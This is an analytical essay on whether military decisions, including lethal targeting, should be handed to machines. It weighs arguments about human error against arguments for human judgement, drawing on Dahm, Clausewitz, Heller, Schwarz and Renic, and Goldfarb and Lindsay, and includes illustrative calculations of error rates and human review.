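# Human Weakness and Human Judgement in Military Decisions, and the Case for Automating Them

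## The dispute and the terms it uses

People make military decisions with too little sleep and information, often while afraid, and against an enemy who is trying to mislead them. Armies have long tried to prevent bad decisions through better selection, drill, staff work and experience. With computers, they can also hand some decisions to machines, but planners, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which ones to hand over. The disputed decisions range from spotting a vehicle in a video feed to ordering a strike to destroy it.

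The weak-link view is that human error, fatigue and emotion are the main limit on what a military system can do, so decisions should move to machines. The judgement view is that human judgement is the decisive strength of a force, and that people should keep the decisions that matter. Both are claims about human factors, the mental, physical and organisational conditions that shape how well people perform in a system. The term also names the science that studies these conditions. A gunner who misreads a map reference after thirty hours awake is a human-factors problem, and so is a radio procedure that lets him pass the reference on without anyone reading it back.

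### The weakest component

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) set out a plan for two decades of research. In it, Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, wrote that by 2030 humans would have become "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". He was blunter that August at a symposium in Ohio, where he said that people were still more capable than machines, but by 2030 "that is absolutely not going to be ..." (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*).

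Dahm's case for autonomy rested on speed and cost, and had little to do with fear or exhaustion. He argued that technology produces more data than people can take in and requires decisions faster than people can make them, so a force that used more autonomous systems would have a time advantage over any adversary limited to human speed. He also argued that autonomy would save money by letting fewer people do the same work. Manpower was the largest of the costs he wanted research to reduce, ahead of energy and sustainment. The argument about cost would hold even if every airman decided perfectly, so it doesn't support the claim that people decide badly.

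The sentence about 2030 is one official's judgement. Dahm described the study as a "rational assessment of what is credibly achievable", not a prediction or a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified statement about what machines will be able to do in twenty years. He also said that the conclusions were his own and not necessarily the official position of the Air Force.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Air Force in 2030* summed up the theme as more computers and fewer humans ("say goodbye to pilots"), although it also printed Dahm's more important line about coupling people to machines. Right after calling humans the weakest component, Dahm wrote that humans and machines would have to become "far more closely coupled", through better interfaces and changes to people themselves. The possible changes he listed included drugs or implants to sharpen memory and alertness, selection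 of recruits by brainwave pattern or genetic marker, and even genetic modification. He conceded that some of this might seem "inherently distasteful" but added that adversaries might do it anyway.

In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality*, Dahm gave the example of finding threats in video. He said the Air Force could fit a helmet with hundreds of brainwave sensors and pick up a viewer's reactions before the viewer could put them into words. The person would still detect the threat, and the machine would only register the detection sooner. He told DVIDS, a US military news service, that many of the benefits of autonomy would depend on deeper coupling of this kind between people and machines.

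Dahm also described a weakness in machines. A highly adaptive system can encounter so many combinations of inputs that testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody can therefore certify how the system will behave, and without certification the Air Force could field only fairly low levels of autonomy. Dahm thought new verification methods might take a decade or more, and he worried that an adversary with no certification rule would meanwhile field such systems first.

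An engineer who finds a weak component can replace it, reinforce it or reduce its load. Dahm recommended all of these for different tasks. A planner who wants to remove people because they are the weakest component must also assume that reinforcing them would cost more or achieve less, and that their replacement will work in situations nobody has tested. Hagel, in his review of the *Report on Technology Horizons*, took the study to mean that the human in 2030 would "no longer be completely in charge", which still leaves the human a role. A later chief scientist, Mica Endsley, told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from functions involving the release of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She wanted automation to help people handle the flood of data.

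### Friction and the commander's eye

The judgement view goes back further. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, the year after his death, used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. Fog hides the enemy until it is too late, rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and a report never reaches the general. Each difficulty is trivial, but together they wreck plans, and no staff can foresee them all. Clausewitz's remedy was what he called *coup d'œil*, French for "glance of the eye", the ability to quickly grasp a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. He paired it with the resolve to act on that truth.

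Defenders of human command infer from Clausewitz that if war consists largely of situations no planner anticipated, a system built on anticipated situations will fail when it matters most. Dahm's worry about untested inputs is much the same point in engineering language. But Clausewitz also offers some support to the other side. He traced a good part of friction to the fact that an army consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay or a mistake, and he thought that danger and exertion made this worse. He also regarded the commander's eye as a rare gift. His argument establishes that war demands judgement, but not that the average tired captain has it, and he had no machine with which to compare the captain.

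American special operations forces have a shorter version, "Humans are more important than hardware," which is the first of U.S. Special Operations Command's *SOF Truths*. The command explains that the right people, well trained and working as a team, will accomplish the mission with whatever equipment they have, while the best equipment cannot make up for the wrong people. SOF News' *SOF Truths* traces the list to 1988 and to Major General David Baratto, who ran the Army's special warfare school and wanted to give his units basic guidance and explain to outsiders how they differed from conventional forces. The other entries on the list concern quality over numbers and the years that training takes.

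The maxim began as an argument about whom to recruit and how long to train them. Most of the hardware it referred to did not recommend targets. A reader can accept it and still let software pick out targets for those well-trained people. The maxim is also a statement of what an organisation values rather than a finding.

### The same split in China and Russia

Chinese military writing contains both views, sometimes from the same leadership. In 2015 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, complained that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The complaint became a slogan, the "five incapables". The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found it in 163 *PLA Daily* articles by the end of 2018, according to *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns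 about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2019). Taipei Times (2023) listed it among the phrases the army was still using to drive improvement campaigns.

It is unclear how far to trust this self-criticism. Blasko, a retired US Army officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, argued in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that the army addresses it to its own troops and does not mean it to deceive foreigners. He also notes that once units were ordered to find problems, some began to stage "problem shows", reporting familiar faults to impress their superiors. Nobody published the share of commanders who fail. In the original Chinese sentence, which Blasko reproduces in a footnote, these commanders cannot do the five things once they are away from their staffs, a condition the slogan omits. These officers depend on help, and a clever machine might reduce that dependence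 or increase it.

As Blasko documents it, China responded with training. The army justified 17 large exercises in 2016 as a cure for the five incapables, and in the summer of 2018 all four services ran sessions on the incapables for senior officers. New equipment was part of the problem. One battalion commander, whose unit lost an exercise despite having the newest Type 99A tanks, explained that his men had studied the older tanks and did not yet fully understand the new ones.

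Mao Zedong claimed that weapons matter in war but "it is people, not things, that are decisive", a line reprinted in *Quotations from Chairman Mao Tse-tung* (1964). He made the claim in his 1938 lectures on protracted war, when Japan had the better army and many Chinese had concluded that defeat was certain. In the lectures, printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he weighed Japan's strength against China's capacity to mobilise its population, wear the invader down and win foreign support over years of fighting. He meant people's numbers, morale and political will far more than the judgement of individual officers. His claim is therefore compatible with a low opinion of the judgement of one's own officers, about which Mao could be scathing. He blamed the "subjective errors" of the Nationalist command for committing China to the wrong kind of warfare in the opening phase.

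Russia, by contrast, wrote in a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI that such weapons can reduce the harm that comes from an "operator's errors, his mental or physical state, moral, religious, ethical attitudes". The submission presents the machine's superiority as "common knowledge" and cites no trial or incident. A soldier's moral attitudes may lead him to shoot a prisoner, but they may also lead him to refuse an order to do so, so using a machine without them removes a safeguard as well as a danger.

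Russia still holds the official who orders the use of a weapon responsible for that use, and it wants operators to monitor the system continuously and be able to end a mission in an emergency. The emergency stop would therefore depend on an alert operator, even though the weapon is promoted as unaffected by the operator's mental state. But Russia rejects "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that a person must have enough understanding, time and power to decide on a use of force. Its diplomats say that the phrase has no general relation to law and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* calls the result a minimalist vision of human oversight.

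### Weapons, loops and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a small drone that circles over a front line, recognises an air-defence radar and dives on it without anyone confirming the target. States disagree on the definition. Russia's 2024 definition covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any involvement of the operator. Read literally, it excludes the drone if the drone counts as ordnance, and it excludes any weapon over which an operator keeps some influence. A government using this definition can therefore oppose or defend "autonomous weapons" while referring to almost no weapons at all.

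A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. It might flag a farmhouse as a probable command post and propose an air strike for an officer to approve. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2010) described Dahm's hope that fast computers would also do the work of large numbers of intelligence analysts, "connecting the dots" in sensor data and recommending action to commanders. These systems are clearly distinct from autonomous weapons in principle, but the distinction is less clear in a busy headquarters, where an officer may approve every recommendation within a few seconds and never use his veto.

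Writers describe the human's position by reference to a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it:

- In the loop, a person must approve each attack. A drone crew watches a truck on a screen and the missile stays on its rail until someone gives the order.
- On the loop, the system attacks by itself and a person can only supervise and stop it. A ship's gun opens fire on incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to switch it off.
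- Out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after activation. The crew that launched the radar-hunting drone has lost contact with it, and it attacks or does not attack on its own.

These arrangements can change in flight. Endsley wanted remotely piloted aircraft to be able to continue a mission if jamming or a fault cut the link to their operators. If the rest of the mission includes firing, losing the link moves the human from inside the loop to outside it. A lack of time can also limit supervision. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, the supervisor has two seconds for each, so he can do little even though he is "on the loop". Partly for such reasons, US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person in every loop.

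International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. Two of its rules, distinction and proportionality, come up constantly. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. A squad may fire on a machine-gunner at an upstairs window but not on the family fleeing by the back door. Proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A parked army lorry is a lawful target, but a commander may not attack it if he or she expects the attack to bring down an inhabited block of flats.

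The two rules put different demands on a machine. Much of distinction is recognition, which testers can score against known answers. Proportionality requires someone to weigh lives against military gain before the event, with no common unit and no known answers. Russia's 2024 paper is imprecise when it speaks of proportionality between military necessity and "the damage caused", because the legal test depends on what the attacker expected when he decided, not on the outcome.

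### Questions that the dispute runs together

Acheson (2017) reports in *Losing control* that at UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2017, speakers on the panel about military effects were generally keener on the technology than speakers on the legal, ethical and technological panels. Organisers choose panellists, so this proves little about what each profession thinks. The panels were also answering different questions, and people on both sides of the dispute move between those questions without saying so.

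One question is whether people or machines perform better at a given task. This is an empirical question, and the task has to be specific. Software may be better than a tired analyst at counting tanks in clear satellite images but worse at telling whether a man running from a trench is surrendering or going for help. The comparison also has to be with real people. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller complains that critics of autonomous weapons measure them against an idealised soldier. One can equally object to measuring real soldiers against an idealised machine, and Dahm's machine of 2030 was still an ideal when he wrote about it.

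Who may rightly decide to kill is a separate question that test scores cannot settle. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, describes the view that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity even if engineers could make them comply fully with the law. It considers this view rather radical but widespread among some states and campaign groups. Someone who holds it can accept that the machine makes fewer mistakes and still object. Conversely, a planner with no moral objection to a machine that kills may refuse to field one because it cannot tell a tractor from a tank.

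Then there is whether adding a person to a machine improves the result. Many proposals assume that it must, and simple arithmetic shows why it may not. Suppose, with invented figures, that software recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 of them are mistakes. An officer reviews them all and stops 30 of the 50, but he also turns down 4 per cent of the 950 sound recommendations, which makes 38. Errors rise from 50 to 58: 20 mistaken strikes and 38 missed ones. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its sound recommendations that he wrongly rejects, review reduces the number of errors only when

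*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, *f* would have to stay below about 3.2 per cent. Two well-known habits make the reviewer less effective. Automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement, raises *f*.

That sum counts every error equally, which few people would do. If a strike on a family's car is ten times as bad as a launcher that gets away, the software alone does 500 units of harm and the software with the same fallible officer does 238, so the officer is well worth having. Experiments can estimate *c* and *f*, but they can't establish how many times worse one error is than the other.

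## The argument that human weakness justifies autonomous weapons

Some roboticists and lawyers would do without the reviewing officer because they expect that machines will one day break the law of war less often than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued this since at least 2009, citing what he calls the "dismal record" of human soldiers. He thinks that if robots spared civilians whom soldiers would have killed, using the robots would be morally required.

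Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), list Arkin's six reasons. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and keep gathering information even if the delay gets it destroyed, whereas a frightened soldier tends to shoot first. It does not feel hate, fear, hunger, exhaustion or stress. It is not prone to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of entering a fight with fixed expectations of the enemy and ignoring whatever contradicts them. Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources, faster. A robot that serves alongside soldiers can also report their violations, and nobody can talk it out of doing so.

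An army can have better sensors, faster processing and honest reporting without letting a robot choose the target. A soldier can carry the sensor, software can combine the data for an officer, and a camera can record a crime. Only the lack of fear, emotion and fixed expectations is a reason to take the person out of the decision, and even here Arkin may be too confident. A robot's owners will let it wait under fire only if they are willing to lose it. Software trained on pictures from one war may also interpret the next war as if it were the same, an error much like scenario fulfilment.

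### Heller's argument

Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, made the longer legal case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He begins with the soldier critics have in mind when they say that machines will never match human judgement. This soldier sees accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear out of his decisions and does what he has decided to do. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

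Heller next argues that some legal rules can be applied without human understanding. A uniform makes its wearer a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A fighter who wants to surrender is protected only once he shows it, for example by raising his hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection because of the act, whatever the motive. In such cases the attacker only has to recognise a visible sign or action, and Heller sees no reason why a machine should do that worse than a person.

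Critics object that an enemy may fake surrender and that only a person can sense the trick. Someone who fakes surrender usually has to put down his weapon in front of armed opponents, so Heller argues that the trick would have died out long ago if soldiers could generally detect it. This is a good argument that soldiers are sometimes fooled, but they may still detect most attempts, since a trick that works one time in five may be worth trying for someone who is about to lose anyway.

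Heller concedes more on proportionality. He accepts that a machine will have difficulty judging the military advantage of a strike or determining when civilian harm becomes excessive. But he argues that soldiers have the same difficulty, and that a more accurate weapon leaves less civilian harm to weigh. Hitting targets more accurately does not protect a civilian whom the weapon has mistaken for a fighter.

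Some situations do call for insight into what another person intends. For these, Heller cites experiments in which bias, exhaustion, overload and anger degraded soldiers' decisions. Since soldiers fail so often, he argues, a machine should not have to be perfect, only to comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. Using a machine that meets this standard is permissible, and he adds that it may even be compulsory, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. If machines meet the standard, people can still object to machine killing as such, but they can no longer appeal to the number of victims.

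Heller says that most critics who argue from consequences already accept this test, and he quotes several. But two of them, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, ask for a weapon that does at least as well as a "competent and conscientious human soldier", which is a higher standard than the average soldier and a much higher one than an exhausted recruit. The test therefore can't be applied until someone specifies which people the machine should be compared with.

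### The children with toy guns

Heller develops his view using a 2012 example from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch expected a soldier to recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but thought a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

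At first Heller assumes a calm soldier and varies the facts. If the guns are visibly toys, the task is to recognise an object, and machines are good at that. If the toys are perfect copies but the mother shouts "put your toys down", the task is to understand a sentence, and the machine may be able to process her language when the soldier doesn't speak it. If the toys are perfect copies and she shouts nothing so clear, Heller concedes that a soldier would be better at understanding why she looks afraid and at telling play from an attack.

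Even the calm soldier has to get four things right, and a mistake in any one of them would kill the children. He must read the mother's look as fear rather than anger, see that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller then replaces him with a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. Hot, noisy fighting surrounds the recruit, and the boys are now fifteen, old enough to be a mortal threat. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

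Small losses of accuracy at each step compound quickly. In an invented example, a soldier who gets each of the four steps right 95 per cent of the time spares the children in 81 per cent of such encounters (0.95⁴), assuming the steps are independent. If exhaustion and fear lower his accuracy to 80 per cent a step, he spares them in 41 per cent.

The harder version changes much more than sleep, so it cannot show how much of the danger comes from fatigue. It also applies the harder conditions only to the soldier, although the noise that wears him down may also keep the machine from hearing the mother's words. Heller has already conceded that the machine is the worse judge when the guns look real and the words are unclear. A machine that spared the children in 30 per cent of encounters would still be a worse choice than the exhausted recruit, who spared them in 41 per cent. The scenario makes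 it plausible that the human advantage shrinks in combat, but whether it disappears depends on how well the machine would do there, which nobody has measured.

### A reply and a rejoinder

In a symposium on Heller's article, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2024) accepted that soldiers are flawed but argued that Heller idealizes machines, just as he accuses his critics of idealizing people. They said he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine, when he should compare them with the systems that armies actually use.

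They also traced two of Heller's figures to their sources. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that is 94.78 per cent accurate. The figure comes from company material, and the system sorts photographs of consumer goods. To show that a machine could tell a real gun from a toy, he cites PatScan, a detector that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. That figure comes from a promotional video, and the detector is meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how well a machine would perform in a street full of smoke where people are trying not to be recognised.

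Schwarz and Renic expect systems trained on scarce, artificial or unsuitable data to be brittle, meaning that a small difference between the training data and the battlefield can greatly change what the weapon does. Software has more trouble recognising what people are doing than what they are holding, because bodies, camera angles and weather all vary. The studies they cite on this point are from 2020 and 2024, so they don't show what a newer system could do. Schwarz and Renic accept that more data and better hardware will probably solve some of these problems, though others may remain. They call it "an article of faith" to insist that machines will eventually outdo people morally in battle.

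Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), grants that makers exaggerate and that nobody knows how far the technology will get, but says his argument doesn't need a perfect machine. The test is "strictly relational", comparing the machine with human soldiers. It applies separately to each kind of combat, and the state that wants to use the weapon has to prove that it passes. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but that this may be "decades from now – and perhaps never" in close fighting in dense cities.

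This is a substantial change in Heller's position. In 2023 he wrote that it was only a matter of time before autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers ever will, and he expected their accuracy to give them a significant advantage in close urban combat. His most vivid example of human weakness is the exhausted recruit among civilians, but he now says that fighting among civilians may be the one setting where autonomous weapons never match soldiers. Navies and air forces can still use the argument, but they need evidence about their own crews.

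Heller answered the objection about training data by arguing that armies cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either, and that a machine can practise without rest. No exercise can make a soldier truly believe that he is about to die, but a machine's training can be realistic without that fear. It must still include realistic dust, damaged sensors, decoys and an enemy who has studied the machine, which are also hard to simulate. One merit of Heller's position is that evidence could refute it. He calls it a prediction, and says that he would happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turned out to be unable to reduce the suffering.

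### Taking soldiers off the battlefield

ASPI Strategist's *The battlefield is no place for soldiers* (2019), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, also argues for automation as a way to spare soldiers' lives. It opens with the last morning of the First World War, when there were 10,944 casualties, including 2,738 deaths, in the six hours after the two sides signed the armistice and before it took effect. The essay argues that people should not do such painful, tedious and dangerous work if there is a reasonable alternative. It predicts that artificial minds will act more ethically than soldiers and make better tactical decisions with fewer errors, and it expects them to replace people in the air and at sea sooner than on land. It offers no test results to support these predictions.

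Protecting soldiers is a strong reason to use machines, even if soldiers never make mistakes. But it can conflict with Heller's test. Suppose a robot is slightly worse than an infantry squad at telling farmers from fighters. Sending the robot instead of the squad would save soldiers but kill more farmers. Heller would forbid sending it, but a government that answers to the soldiers' families may well do so.

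The ASPI essay also names 34 places where soldiers committed massacres or other war crimes in the Second World War, among them Nanking, Lidice and Katyn. These atrocities are poor examples of human weakness. The killings at Katyn, for example, happened because the Soviet leadership ordered them, not because soldiers lacked sleep. A government that wants a massacre can give the task to machines. Heller describes a safeguard in Arkin's design. The robot stores the law of war as permanent constraints, and changing them requires permission from two key-holders, so the safeguard fails if both want the killing.

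### Error rates

As an argument for handing decisions to attack over to machines, the case needs four premises:

1. Soldiers often attack the wrong people or things.
2. Machines would do so less often in the same situations.
3. Only the rate of wrongful attacks matters.
4. No cheaper remedy would reduce the errors as much.

There is plenty of evidence that soldiers make mistakes. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that the United States lost. They also report that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In a 2023 article, Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

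All these figures are shares of the losses and do not measure how often soldiers make mistakes. The American share in the Gulf figures is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight of those vehicles. Had they destroyed 100, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 21 per cent of the losses instead of 77. Calculating an error rate would also require counting the times soldiers looked at a vehicle or a person and decided correctly. Marta Bo, who also replied to Heller in the symposium, objected that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller called this a legitimate concern but answered that psychologists have found ways to study such decisions without lethal experiments. Their experiments can show that performance falls under stress, but using them to estimate an error rate for a particular battle takes a good deal of guesswork.

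The machine's rate is even harder to find. Trabucco and Heller propose to break each legal rule into the tasks it requires, measure soldiers and machines on those tasks, estimate how far each could improve, and then map the situations in which one does better. One of their examples is a parked lorry full of building supplies. The attacker has to recognise it as a vehicle, then as a lorry, then as civilian, and finally see that its cargo is for civilian building work and is not ammunition. In the other example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. The attacker must not mistake their clothes for uniforms, anything they wear for a militia's badge, their work for digging trenches or their sickles for rifles. Trabucco and Heller think machines might eventually do better than soldiers at this, but say nobody can settle the question without the research.

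A detector's good score in a test might not carry over to the field. In a street of 1,000 people, ten of them with rifles, a detector that is wrong about 5 per cent of the armed people and 5 per cent of the unarmed ones would flag about 59 people, about 50 of them unarmed. One therefore can't judge how reliable its flags are from "95 per cent" accuracy without knowing how many people are armed. The same is true of a soldier with the same error rates, so this is no argument for keeping him. Heller criticises human commanders for ignoring such base rates. In a hypothetical case he takes from the RAND Corporation, a commander strikes a white Jeep with a black roof because it matches his intelligence, without asking how many cars in the area look the same.

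The enemy can also change a weapon's error rate. Once enemy forces learn which features a weapon uses to identify targets, they can hide those features, fake them or put them on something harmless, and the error rate measured in earlier tests no longer applies. Soldiers also fall for tricks, but they can hear about a new one over the radio in the evening and watch for it the next morning.

### Whether only the rate matters

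Heller asks what the moral argument against a weapon would be if its unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable errors. He weighs errors by the number of civilians killed and does not discuss the possibility that many weapons share the same flaw. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. One force sends 100 soldiers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack during an operation. Another sends 100 weapons that run the same software, with a 1 per cent chance that something in the operation triggers a flaw in all of them at once.

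| | 100 soldiers | 100 weapons sharing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | below 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same and the spread is very different. If *n* is the number of attackers, *p* the chance that each one errs and *r* the correlation between their errors, the variance of the total is

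*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*].

The correlation between errors, *r*, is 0 for the soldiers and 1 for the weapons, which gives variances of 0.99 and 99. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost eleven times as large as with independent errors.

Most governments would have reason to prefer one force to the other, even if both caused the same number of deaths over very many operations. A hundred wrongful attacks in an afternoon could overwhelm every hospital in the region or widen the war before anyone worked out what had happened. If the enemy discovers what triggers the attacks, he can set them off when it suits him, and the 1 per cent figure no longer applies.

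The example is too favourable to the soldiers, though, because real soldiers share briefings, rumours and officers, so their errors are correlated too. Heller argues that the pressure to agree within a group makes individual biases worse, and an order to take no prisoners can affect a whole battalion. A shared flaw in software also has one advantage, since one correction repairs every weapon. The army could send its weapons out ten at a time and stop if the first ten went wrong. That would reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks from 1 to 0.1, well below the soldiers' figure, provided someone was watching and could stop the rest in time.

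So a state that wants to pass Heller's test should have to show a low average and also say how many weapons could fail together and how quickly anyone could stop them.

### Cheaper remedies

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, would spend the money on better ethical training and monitoring for soldiers. Heller thinks this would mostly fail. He quotes a US Army review which found that techniques for reducing bias, such as considering the opposite of the decision one is about to make, need time that soldiers in combat may not have. Canadian defence researchers concluded that broad fixes for such biases were not possible. Telling people about their biases has shown no consistent benefit, and in one study of naval air defence, experienced officers had the same biases as trainees.

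This is decent evidence against trying to train bias out of people, but an army has other ways to prevent errors. Heller reports that the one promising remedy for emotional decisions is to change the setting in which people make them, but he sets it aside because soldiers do not choose the settings they meet in combat. Their commanders, however, control much of the setting, including how long a recruit goes without relief, how far the barrier stands from a checkpoint, and when he may open fire. In the toy-gun case, someone could have relieved the recruit so that he could sleep.

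Machines can help without taking over the decision. If software can tell a toy gun from a real one, it can warn the soldier. If he shoots too early because he fears for his life, the army can send a remotely operated vehicle and let a rested operator decide from somewhere safe. Trabucco and Heller's own plan includes asking whether human performance can improve, so a fair comparison would be between autonomous weapons and soldiers with this sort of help, at a similar cost.

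These remedies have limits. Heller points out that a drone operator sees few of the cues that reveal what a person intends, and that jamming can cut the link to a remote vehicle. He also distrusts human supervision during combat and would rather have people certify a weapon beforehand. His case against these remedies is strongest where people are too slow, as on a ship that has seconds to shoot down several missiles. A well-rested crew would still be too slow, and a weapon that fires only at incoming missiles is unlikely to encounter hard cases such as a child with a toy gun.

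## The argument that human judgement should decide the use of force

People who want human judgement to govern the use of force are mostly thinking of decisions that are slower and less clear than stopping a missile. They make four claims that are easy to confuse, though a reader can reject any one and keep the rest. They argue that judgement becomes more valuable as computers get better at prediction, that people read intentions better than machines do in close combat, that people can show mercy or refuse an order, and that a person can answer for a killing and grasp what it means.

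### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect machine learning to make good data and clear judgement more valuable in war. Predictions are of little use without them, so as machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, demand for both should rise, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

Their model divides a decision into four parts. Data are the reports and sensor readings that come in. Prediction is filling in what the data leave out, which includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement is deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Action is carrying out the choice. This sense of judgement is much narrower than the ordinary one. The commander's eye that Clausewitz admired would fall mostly under prediction, the part machines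 are taking over.

Suppose an officer must decide whether to send a supply convoy down a road where the enemy may have laid mines. Holding the convoy back is worth nothing, getting it through is worth 10, and losing it costs *L*. If software puts the chance of losing it at *q*, the officer should send it only when

*q* < 10 / (10 + *L*).

Finding *q* is prediction, but choosing *L* is judgement, because officers cannot work out the right value from any amount of data about mines. An officer who sets the loss at 90 will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, while one who sets it at 990 will accept only 1 per cent.

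In an earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorted military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

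Software is well suited to deciding when helicopter parts need replacing. An air force has years of vibration readings and records of which gearboxes failed, and mechanics soon find out whether a forecast was right. The judgement is also simple enough to make in advance. If, to use invented figures, replacing a gearbox early wastes $20,000 and a failure in flight costs $10 million, including a value for the crew's lives, mechanics should replace it once the chance of failure before the next inspection exceeds 0.2 per cent. A person has to set that value only once, and software can then apply it to the whole fleet. Lindsay, quoted by OODA Loop, a site for business and security analysts, said armies should be looking at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs".

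Choosing the aim of a campaign is at the other extreme. A government whose neighbour has seized a border province might try to retake all of it, hold the line and bargain, or inflict enough losses on the occupiers that the neighbour leaves. Few past wars resemble this one, and the enemy hides his intentions and changes them in response. Software might estimate how many soldiers would die under each plan, but it could not calculate from the data how many lives the province is worth. The cabinet, the opposition and the allies will disagree about that. Their disagreement is about values, so a better forecast may narrow it but won't end it.

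The model is persuasive about which tasks to automate first. It gives less support to keeping a person in each decision to attack, because judgement can be valuable without being exercised often. Someone can choose *L* once and let software apply it to every convoy for a year. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that if people can specify in advance which action suits which conditions, one judgement can govern many cases, and decisions move to the top of the organisation. They expect the opposite in most of war, where cases vary so much that junior soldiers will have to make more judgements of their own. That is a forecast about how varied the cases will be, and it doesn't follow from prediction becoming easier.

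Better prediction can even make judgement matter less. If the software could always predict with certainty whether a convoy would get through, both officers would give the same orders, whatever their disagreement over *L*. Goldfarb and two other economists, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, had studied the general problem in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. According to the abstract in The Living Library, they found that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In complex settings, how better prediction affected the importance of judgement depended greatly on whether it made automation possible.

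The table lists targeting errors under clear goals and sparse data, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it against autonomous weapons. On this account, the weapon lacks information, and a human helps only if he has information that the weapon does not, or notices that the weapon's information is bad. He may well do so, but that is a claim about perception, and the economics can't establish it.

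### Whether newer systems have moved the boundary

Writing about statistical prediction in 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay said that recent progress had not come from automating the human mind. Language models have since made the boundary between prediction and judgement harder to draw. A model can now draft several courses of action for a staff, list the likely drawbacks of each and write an argument for one of them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) noted in *Algorithm Aversion Among United States Military Academy Cadets* that by April 2026 the United States was using AI decision-support systems in its war against Iran. This use shows that commanders want such systems, but not that the recommendations are good.

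Lindsay remained sceptical after ChatGPT's release. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) he argued that commercial AI succeeds thanks to favourable institutions that may not exist in war. A bank that uses software to detect fraud can rely on courts, contracts and shared standards of record-keeping, while an army in enemy territory has much less of this support. Even with a more fluent model, the enemy still hides and fakes data, and allies still want different things.

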